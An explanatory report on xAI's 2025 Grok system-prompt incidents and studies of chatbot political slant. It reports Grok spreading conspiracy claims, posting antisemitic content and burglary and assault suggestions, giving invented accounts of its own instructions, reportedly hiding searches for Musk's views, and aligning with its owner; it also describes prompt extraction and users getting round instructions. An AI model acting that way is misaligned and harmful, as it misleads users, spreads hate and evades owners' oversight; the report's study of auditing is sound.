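# Grok's system-prompt incidents of 2025 and company control over a chatbot's politics

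## How system prompts work, and the February and May 2025 edits blamed on employees

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that news reports were calling SpaceXAI by October 2026. In February, May and July 2025, changes to Grok's hidden instructions altered its answers on politically charged subjects. xAI attributed the first two changes to people acting without approval and the third to old instructions that a software update had brought back. The episodes started a dispute about ideological shaping, which here means changing a chatbot so that its answers favour a political or social viewpoint, whether or not the company discloses the change.

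Musk had complained for years about the "woke AI" of Google and OpenAI, and he pitched Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Newsday (2025). But Grok's answers often contradicted his own views on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a column from the week of the May episode.

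People used Grok in a chat app, where conversations were private, and through @grok, an account on Musk's social network X that replied publicly when users tagged it under a post with a question. By the spring of 2025, according to Platformer, X users were regularly asking @grok to settle their arguments. The public could therefore see a fault in the account's replies within minutes, but would learn of a fault in the app only if somebody shared a screenshot.

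### The layers that shape an answer

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then adjust it with worked examples and human ratings. This underlying model stays the same until someone trains it again. Training can affect a model's politics. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites internal documents, reviewed by Business Insider, in which xAI advised the people labelling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". But training is a slow way to change a model, and in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, explains that removing even one false fact from a trained model is time-consuming and technically difficult.

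The system prompt is text that the company places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Users usually don't see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the order of priority that models are supposed to follow, from highest to lowest: the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and results from tools such as web search. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted material and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse.

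In the search step, the chatbot looks up web pages or X posts and uses them in its answer. It gives commands in search results the lowest priority but draws much of its factual content from those results, so an instruction about which results to discard can change a conclusion without mentioning it. Users write none of the layers except their own messages.

A company can edit a system prompt without retraining the model. The change takes effect in the next conversation and can be reversed just as quickly. Companies edit their prompts constantly. Drew Breunig's review of the roughly 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cited by Platformer, found many "hotfixes", snippets that patch problems discovered after release. Anthropic used one to tell Claude that Trump was president, because its training data ended before he took office. Neumann, Pi and Singh found that Claude's instructions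 at first permitted sexual and violent fiction, then prohibited it within months.

Most users have no way of noticing such a change. They may know that a chatbot has a system prompt without knowing what it currently contains. Only about 12% of the 109 people Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed had no idea that system prompts existed. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that when one business builds on another's model, each can add its own instructions without seeing the other's. Grok's case was simpler because xAI both trained the model and acted as its operator, meaning here the company that runs the chatbot and writes its system prompt.

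The system prompt is also a crude tool, and a line added to it may have more effect than intended, or less. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," the AI researcher Patrick Hall told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025); they are still predicting the next word. *Position is Power* tested six commercial models on 50 demographic groups, placing information about a person's group either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models wrote more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap between the two placements grew with model size. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), a survey of where values enter language models, notes that models do not always act on the positions stated in a prompt.

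An outsider's best evidence of what a hidden prompt contains is confirmation by the company. The next best is text that users extract by getting the model to reproduce its instructions, which can be accurate, particularly when several attempts return the same words. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of automated extraction, scored the text it extracted from a later model, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 0.89 for similarity of meaning to the prompt xAI had published, where identical texts score 1. The weakest evidence is the chatbot's own explanation of its behavior. A language model asked for a reason will generate a plausible one whether or not it has access to the cause, and a model connected to X may be repeating X users' guesses.

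### February: an instruction about sources

xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed its owner. When they asked who in America deserved the death penalty, Grok named Donald Trump or Musk. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named the same two men. xAI handled the death-penalty answers by adding an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and promised a proper repair later. So in the week of the first incident xAI was already using prompt edits, openly, to deal with awkward political output.

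A different edit concerned Grok's answers about misinformation. eWeek reported that an X user asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when sourcing an answer about the biggest disinformation spreader on X, and that Grok's list included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Screenshots from a user calling himself Wyatt Walls spread the discovery. The restriction also appeared without users asking for it in Grok 3's "Think" setting, which displayed the model's intermediate reasoning. MacRumors (2025) described screenshots in which that reasoning mentioned the restriction.

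The instruction affected how Grok used search results. When a user asked who spreads misinformation, Grok searched, and the instruction made it ignore any results that named Musk or Trump and base its answer on the rest. A reader of the answer would not have noticed anything wrong. The underlying model had not changed, though, and Walls soon got around the instruction. VentureBeat published the result, a profane message addressed to both men about the extent of their reach.

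Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the edit on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that an employee had pushed the change believing it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and that Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out. The February instruction is the most secure evidence about either edit because the extracted text and the company's confirmation agree.

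Babuschkin also argued that the system was working because users had been able to see the problem. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote in a post that The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread misinformation* quotes at length. The Decoder objected that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this line only kept the instructions from appearing in ordinary answers. That may be so, but in February xAI was not yet publishing its prompts routinely, and its openness meant that it did little to stop people from getting Grok to reveal them.

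VentureBeat collected skeptical reactions to the story about the employee. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user, Chet Long, answered that of course they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, objected to managers blaming a subordinate in public. None of them produced evidence that someone senior had ordered the edit. xAI's own account was not quite consistent about whether the change had been reviewed. Babuschkin described a change made without asking anyone, while The Decoder also reported that a review had taken place and missed it. On either version, xAI's change control (the rules on who may alter a running system, who must approve the change and what record is kept) failed to stop a line that named the company's owner.

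Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. When The Decoder repeated the misinformation question in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name a biggest spreader, however the reporter rephrased it, and Grok questioned the definition of misinformation in terms close to Musk's own. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other means, such as further training, though a few tests by one outlet cannot rule out an ordinary change in Grok's search results. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Babuschkin answered a call for openness about these other controls with "Good point".

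### 14 May: "white genocide" under every post

The next edit affected the @grok reply account, where the results were publicly visible. On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. A user who asked how often HBO had changed its name got the answer (twice since 2020) and then, with no transition, a paragraph on farm attacks. Another asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, and that reply also brought up South Africa. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduces both replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph she had taken at a dog show with the words "is this true?" and received the same material. NBC News counted more than 20 such replies, according to The Daily Beast, and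 CNBC reproduced the behaviour itself. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologise and return to the topic. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

The claim that white South African farmers are victims of a genocide has circulated on the far right for years. Nolan and Smith cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. In May 2025, two days before the replies began, the Trump administration admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees while keeping most other refugee resettlement suspended. Trump said they were fleeing genocide, which the South African government denied. Musk, who was born in South Africa and was then advising Trump, had long promoted similar claims.

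Several researchers guessed the mechanism before xAI commented. Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot output normally varies and these replies kept making nearly identical points. Guzdial inferred from the off-topic replies that text had been placed in front of every message, since a more careful change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) would have affected only questions about South Africa. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but did not rule out other causes, such as fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) whose effects had spread too broadly. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like the kind of bug that follows a recent patch but hoped it was not, seeing serious harm in owners slanting a popular chatbot's answers "on the fly".

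xAI answered late on Thursday. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, put the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and called it "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had violated the company's policies and values, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

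So the company confirmed that someone had edited a prompt, when it happened, and roughly what the edit was meant to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts AI failures by cause, lists the episode under system prompts, but its only evidence is the company's statement. The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta immediately wondered whether publishing the prompts, as the company had promised, would be "transparency theater". By July, the programmer Simon Willison was finding differences between the published prompt and the one actually running in the product.

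A day after the South Africa replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure of around six million but cast doubt on it because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", though it also condemned the genocide and called its scale undeniable (The Independent, 2025). Questioned further, Grok blamed the unauthorised change of 14 May. In another answer, reported by Futurism (2025), it called its original reply "nuanced, not skeptical". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed the Holocaust reply to the earlier edit. But The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected, and the explanation quoted by The Independent and Futurism came from Grok.

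An approved instruction, rather than a rogue edit, may have been the cause. According to the Associated Press, the approved instructions visible on GitHub that Thursday included one telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model that applied this instruction indiscriminately could well doubt the Holocaust death toll. By 21 May, The Decoder found Grok answering on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

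### What xAI did not disclose

The wording of the May edit has never become public. The closest available text is one that Grok gave to Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, as its "verbatim" system prompt. It told Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reported Tufekci's warning that Grok might have invented the text. The second half of the text fits Grok's behaviour, but the first half fits badly, because the reply about HBO expressed scepticism of both sides and a reply about a baseball player's statistics noted that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. Either Grok followed half of a real instruction, or it made up a plausible one from the complaints it was reading.

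Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, leaned toward the second view. He thought that Grok had assembled the text from available evidence and that the real instruction had been given to a separate model, which searched the web and X and passed Grok a "Post Analysis" to work from. Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. If Fraser was right, a user who extracted Grok's system prompt that day would not have found the instruction there. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" does not make clear which component was edited.

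Grok's other explanations are no help, because they contradict one another. It told Fortune's reporters that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide claim. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it told CNBC nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. It told Mediaite, for *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight, which does not match the prompt edit that xAI announced later the same day. Then, in a reply to xAI's post, it blamed "some rogue employee". CNN opened its story by attributing that phrase to the company, but xAI's statement does not contain it. The statement does not explicitly say that an employee made the change, although its promise to stop employees from editing prompts without review implies it.

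Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory* pointed to that omission and suggested that Musk himself might have made the change. The day before the replies began, Musk had shared a video of white crosses by a South African road with the comment "So many crosses". The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the monument commemorates farmers of every race. Gizmodo answered the objection that Musk would have been asleep at 3:15 a.m. in California by noting that he was on his way to Qatar, where it was early afternoon. This amounts to a motive and an opportunity, but Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof and that staff might have acted on their own to please Musk. When a Rolling Stone writer put the theory to Grok, it gave the obvious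 counter-argument that the head of the company would have no need to act in secret.

In February, Babuschkin denied outright that Musk was involved. The May statement does not mention Musk or explain how the editor got past the review. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed the person responsible and whether it would name them, but had received no reply when it published its story.

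## The July 2025 antisemitic posts and xAI's account of their cause

The third incident began on Friday 4 July 2025, when Musk announced on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference" when they asked it questions. He gave no details. He had been unhappy with Grok's answers for weeks. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found numerous falsehoods among the replies, such as the claim that second-hand smoke does not exist.

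### From the announcement to the shutdown

On Sunday 6 July at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added several lines to the prompts on its GitHub page, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were "well substantiated". Wyatt Walls, who had publicised the February instruction, noticed a larger edit at about the same time that deleted warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. The blogger thezvi quotes his post in *No, Grok, No*.

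Grok's replies had drawn attention before xAI published those lines. In one thread, users led it question by question from "ideological biases" in Hollywood to the claim that Jewish executives dominate the studios and that critics consider their influence subversive. But on the Saturday it also wrote that weather service cuts made by Trump and pushed by Musk had contributed to the deaths in that weekend's Texas floods. By Tuesday morning users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests by the newspaper that also found a rightward shift by 11 July.

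At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind the @grok reply account. The worst posts came the next day. Many concerned "Cindy Steinberg", the name on a troll account that had called the children who died in the floods "future fascists". Grok said a woman in a screenshot of a video was Steinberg and treated the Jewish surname as part of a pattern. NPR found what appeared to be the same video in a 2021 TikTok post, and the woman in it seemed to have no connection with the X account Grok had tagged.

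When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a bipartisan letter signed by members of both houses of Congress. Jewish Insider reports that Grok also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him.

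xAI disabled the reply account at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, a little over 16 hours after the code update. The same day it deleted the published line about politically incorrect claims. Users could still talk to Grok in the private chat tab, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that night xAI launched its next model, Grok 4. On 12 July the company apologised for what it called "horrific behavior", published a technical explanation and switched the reply account back on.

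### The restored instructions

xAI's explanation, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces at length, traced the fault to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". Before a model can answer a post, other software has to collect the post and the conversation around it, attach the company's instructions and pass everything to the model as text. According to xAI, the update made this software attach a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. It had not changed the underlying model.

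The restored text had eleven instructions. Several were harmless, such as one telling Grok to reply in the language of the post. Another called Grok "maximally based". The New York Times, quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), explained "based" as slang for being true to oneself, which the far right has adopted as praise for comments against mainstream opinion. The text also included the "extremely skeptical" instruction that had been on GitHub in May, so at least some of what xAI now called deprecated had been its official prompt less than two months earlier.

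To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system and run it again to see whether the fault disappears. The company blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat information already in the post. xAI said that together these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

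None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and in a thread about baseball they would probably have produced chatty replies about baseball. But if someone tags @grok in an antisemitic post, Grok is instructed to match the post's tone without repeating its content, so it can't simply agree and has to add something, preferably striking enough to be engaging. The line about political correctness removes a reason for restraint. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next person to tag the account gives it a more extreme conversation to match. thezvi describes a similar spiral within the model, in which writing something hateful makes more hateful text the most likely continuation.

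Users exploited Grok's compliance. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it into "recommending a second Holocaust". Musk's remark that the chatbot was too compliant was therefore accurate, but it left out the reason. xAI later said that its own software had instructed Grok to match the people talking to it. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, had told the Washington Post for *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question was whether users had prodded Grok into its rants or the instructions had been flawed all along. xAI's statement amounts to an admission that both happened.

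### How well the explanation fits the evidence

The timing of the worst posts supports xAI's account. News reports date the praise of Hitler to 8 July, inside the 16-hour window. The behaviour also seems to have been confined to the reply account, since thezvi knew of no similar reports about the private chatbot. If xAI had retrained a model that both products shared, the private chatbot should have shown some of the same behaviour, although outsiders could not confirm that the two were running identical models. The Post's headline may also offer slight independent support for the wording in xAI's statement. Stanford lists the headline under 11 July, and it already quoted the phrase "tell like it is", while xAI's statement appeared late that night at the earliest.

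The published line about politically incorrect claims is a less likely cause of the posts than it first seemed. thezvi was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing comparable. xAI deleted the line on 8 July but, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, put it back in the revised prompt after the apology, with an added demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The new prompt also told Grok to assume that X users, as well as the media, are biased.

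The antisemitic remarks that nobody seems to have asked for are harder to explain. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes Grok bringing up Steinberg in unrelated posts and using "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without prompting. A chatbot that only mirrors users should not introduce a subject they have not mentioned. The "88", however, appeared in a thread where a user had already asked for a joke about the Holocaust. Posts to Grok can also carry invisible instructions, as thezvi points out, so a screenshot may not show everything that Grok received. Under one of the restored lines that xAI did not blame, Grok "must mention" any news, backstory or world event related to a post. The Steinberg story was spreading on X, so that line could have led Grok to mention her in other conversations. This is a guess, though. xAI did not publish its test results,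 so nobody outside the company can say what each line did.

The Hollywood replies are a more serious problem for xAI's account because they came before the 7 July update. They also came before xAI published its new lines on 6 July, although the company may already have been using them. Users' leading questions partly explain what Grok wrote, and it attributed the worst claims to "critics", but it was still repeating antisemitic material when users steered it that way. The restored instructions plausibly explain why the replies became so much worse on 8 July, but they cannot explain why Grok was already doing this at the weekend.

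Messing, a researcher interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Walls thought Musk's posts suggested fine-tuning. But Walls, at least, commented before xAI released the restored instructions, when the published edit was the only prompt change he could examine. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote in an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, that no changes to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" had played a part.

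However, Musk had blamed the underlying model on 12 July, the day of the apology. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "mechahitler" and a model that he described with a crude insult for liberals. He had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was answering a user who had complained that Grok still accepted, among other things, that human activity drives climate change, so he was describing the difficulty of steering Grok's politics, not diagnosing what broke on 7 July.

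Musk's remark and Lim's letter can both be true if Lim was denying that xAI had changed the model that week and Musk was complaining about what it had learned long before. A model can follow an instruction to match an extremist's tone only if it has absorbed enough extremist writing to imitate it. xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is therefore true of what triggered the posts but not of their content. Musk's post is also rare direct evidence of who works on Grok's prompt. In February Babuschkin had stressed that Musk was not involved in the edit that protected him, but by July Musk was publicly describing the hours he had spent editing the prompt.

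xAI said that it normally tests the @grok prompt against the range of "personas" found on X before releasing a change, but its statement did not disclose whether the 7 July update passed those tests or went live without them. The review of prompt edits that xAI had promised in May might not have caught the change, because it came through an update to other software. xAI had also promised round-the-clock monitoring, yet the @grok account stayed on until mid-afternoon on 8 July, although staff said they had noticed the bad replies that morning. Outsiders could not fully check the restored text either. Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

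### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Less than two days after Grok 4's release, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other controversial subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

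In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription to test this himself. He asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok's displayed reasoning showed it searching the web for Musk's stance, then searching X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Grok also responded differently when Willison changed the wording to ask whom "one" should support. It ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a table comparing each side's arguments.

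Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain the searches. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the directions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt included an instruction to use sources representing all parties on controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred whose views to look up from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it searched for Musk's. The change of wording fits this guess, because a question about what "one" should think doesn't require Grok to have a view of its own. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended the behaviour.

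xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI had found a related fault in questions about Grok's surname. Having none, Grok 4 searched the internet and came back with "MechaHitler", because jokes about the previous week's posts were now among the results. An embarrassment caused by one version of Grok had reached its successor through the search step.

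xAI had started working on a remedy two days earlier. In a note in the prompt, quoted by The Decoder, a developer wrote that forming opinions from Musk's statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025) found a separate change telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences.

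xAI had been able to undo the February edit by deleting one sentence from the prompt. With Grok 4, as far as Willison could discover, no such sentence existed. The habit came from the way the trained model reasoned about itself once it had a search tool, so somebody who read only the prompt would have missed it, and xAI had nothing to delete. The company could add an instruction against the habit and hope that the model followed it until a later round of training removed the cause.

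Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, called the searches "deliberate deception", partly because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed Grok trying to hide them. But a model's attempt to hide something is poor evidence of what its makers intended, and Masnick produced no instruction or witness. The lack of an instruction does not clear xAI either, because the company had trained the model and outsiders could not tell whether that training had encouraged deference to Musk. Users who never opened the reasoning display could also receive an answer based on Musk's opinions without knowing it, whether or not anyone had planned this.

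### Official reactions and Yaccarino's resignation

Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians, according to Maginative. In Washington, several groups of lawmakers wrote to xAI or to the Pentagon, which had announced a $200 million contract with the company within days of the posts. Lim's August letter, in which she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", was a reply to one group of House members. The bipartisan task force had asked xAI on 21 July what testing it did before the May and July updates and whether it had seen any warning signs. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led that letter, later complained that xAI had answered none of its questions, according to her office.

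Linda Yaccarino announced on the morning of 9 July, the day after the shutdown, that she was stepping down as chief executive of X. In her message she looked forward to "a new chapter with @xai". As NPR noted, she did not indicate whether Grok had anything to do with her decision, and only the timing connects her departure with the posts.

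## What outside tests show about Grok's political answers

Screenshots exposed Grok's worst posts of May and July 2025, but they are poor evidence of how it answers ordinary questions about taxes or abortion, since people mostly share the answers that shock them. Reporters and academics have tried to measure Grok's politics more systematically. Their studies measured different things, which helps explain why some rank Grok as the most left-leaning of the major chatbots and others as the most conservative. Only the New York Times tested the effect of xAI's prompt edits.

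### The New York Times test

The newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to successive versions of Grok. Its reporters used Grok's API, which lets developers connect the model to their own software. As The Decoder explains, they combined the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, to recreate versions of Grok that the company had already replaced.

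By 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a drift to the right from May onwards, interrupted just after the antisemitic posts by an update that moved the answers sharply left. xAI reversed that update within days. The recreated Grok gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite" on 8 July and as two on 11 July.

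This is the best evidence that prompt edits changed Grok's politics. If testers keep the model constant and vary only the prompt, any difference beyond random variation must come from the prompt. The Times also tested the version sold to businesses, which it called "Unprompted Grok" because it ran without these instructions. That version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. But the reporters worked from known prompts, which did not always match the prompt running in the product, so the test may not reproduce exactly what users saw.

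The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. xAI certainly edited the prompt on purpose, and Musk had said publicly what he disliked about the answers. In one example from the Times's reporting, cited by WBUR (2025), Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. But some effects of the edits were probably unintended, since nothing suggests that Musk wanted a third of the answers to move left.

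### Why other studies rank Grok differently

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of chatbots' answers. In their first study, from May 2025, they put questions on 30 contested topics, such as the death penalty and school vouchers, to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs, without naming the models, to 10,007 people, who made 180,126 assessments. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's the second most. When the researchers repeated the study with models available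 by late summer, people rated Grok the most slanted. Hall called this "quite surprising" in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, given Musk's hostility to "woke" AI.

Both findings can be true because the Times compared Grok with its own earlier versions, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared it with other companies' models. A chatbot that starts well to the left can move right on most questions and still be left of its competitors. The choice of questions also matters, since several of the 30 topics were social issues, on which the Times saw Grok moving left. If the raters saw answers Grok gave without the public prompt, their ratings would not reflect any effects of the July edits.

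A ranking of models at one date cannot show whether a particular edit caused Grok's position. The first study also tested its own prompt change by adding a short instruction to be neutral, and raters, especially Republicans, then saw less slant in the answers.

Other measures put Grok at the opposite end. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer questions from a large election survey as if they were American voters, then placed them on the same left–right scale as the human respondents. xAI's models were the most conservative on average, though playing a voter is a different task from answering a user. A Washington Post test from June 2026, summarised by The Decoder, checked whether each answer gave arguments from one side or both. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still leaned left more often than right. OpenAI's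 GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers.

The person asking can also affect the result. Language models tend to agree with whoever seems to be talking to them, which is known as sycophancy, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that they do this even with researchers. The study ran three standard questionnaires on six leading models, and the answers shifted considerably when it added a cue that the questioner was a conservative Republican. Some of the leftward lean in published tests may therefore occur because models answer as if the people giving political questionnaires are liberal.

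### Detecting a change from outside

The Times needed xAI's old prompts to run its test. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a method that works without them. It adapts a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether someone else's chatbot was using a copied system prompt.

The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic (Kröger and Barkett used five in each experiment) and asks the chatbot each one several times, because its answers vary. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again. A separate program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The auditor averages the vectors from each round and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

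Two rounds of answers will differ a little even if the company has changed nothing. To see how much difference chance produces, the auditor pools both rounds' answers to each question, shuffles them into two new groups and measures the similarity again. The auditor repeats this many times and reports a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce groups at least as different as the real ones.

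A made-up example with one question and two-number vectors shows the arithmetic. Suppose all four early answers have the vector (0.9, 0.1) and all four later ones have (0.1, 0.9). The similarity of the averages is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped, give a similarity that low. Two in 70 is about 3%, so the method detects a change. Suppose instead that the early round had three answers of the first kind and one of the second, and the later round had the reverse. The similarity would be about 0.72, and 34 of the 70 divisions, or 49%, would give a similarity at least that low, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect a change.

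Kröger and Barkett tested the method on their own prompt edits. In some, they told a model to answer as a believer in a particular religion, and in others, to sympathise with a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases. For Grok 4, they rewrote several lines of xAI's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian outlook. In 50 comparisons, the method flagged all 37 in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it had not.

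The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because all 37 positive cases used the same rewritten prompt, with an explicit instruction to prioritise "traditional values". The experiment therefore tested only one, fairly obvious edit. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 13 unchanged pairs would also produce no false alarms about half the time. The "neutral" starting prompt already contained xAI's lines about politically incorrect claims and biased media. Kröger and Barkett wanted to use the May 2025 edit, but xAI never published it.

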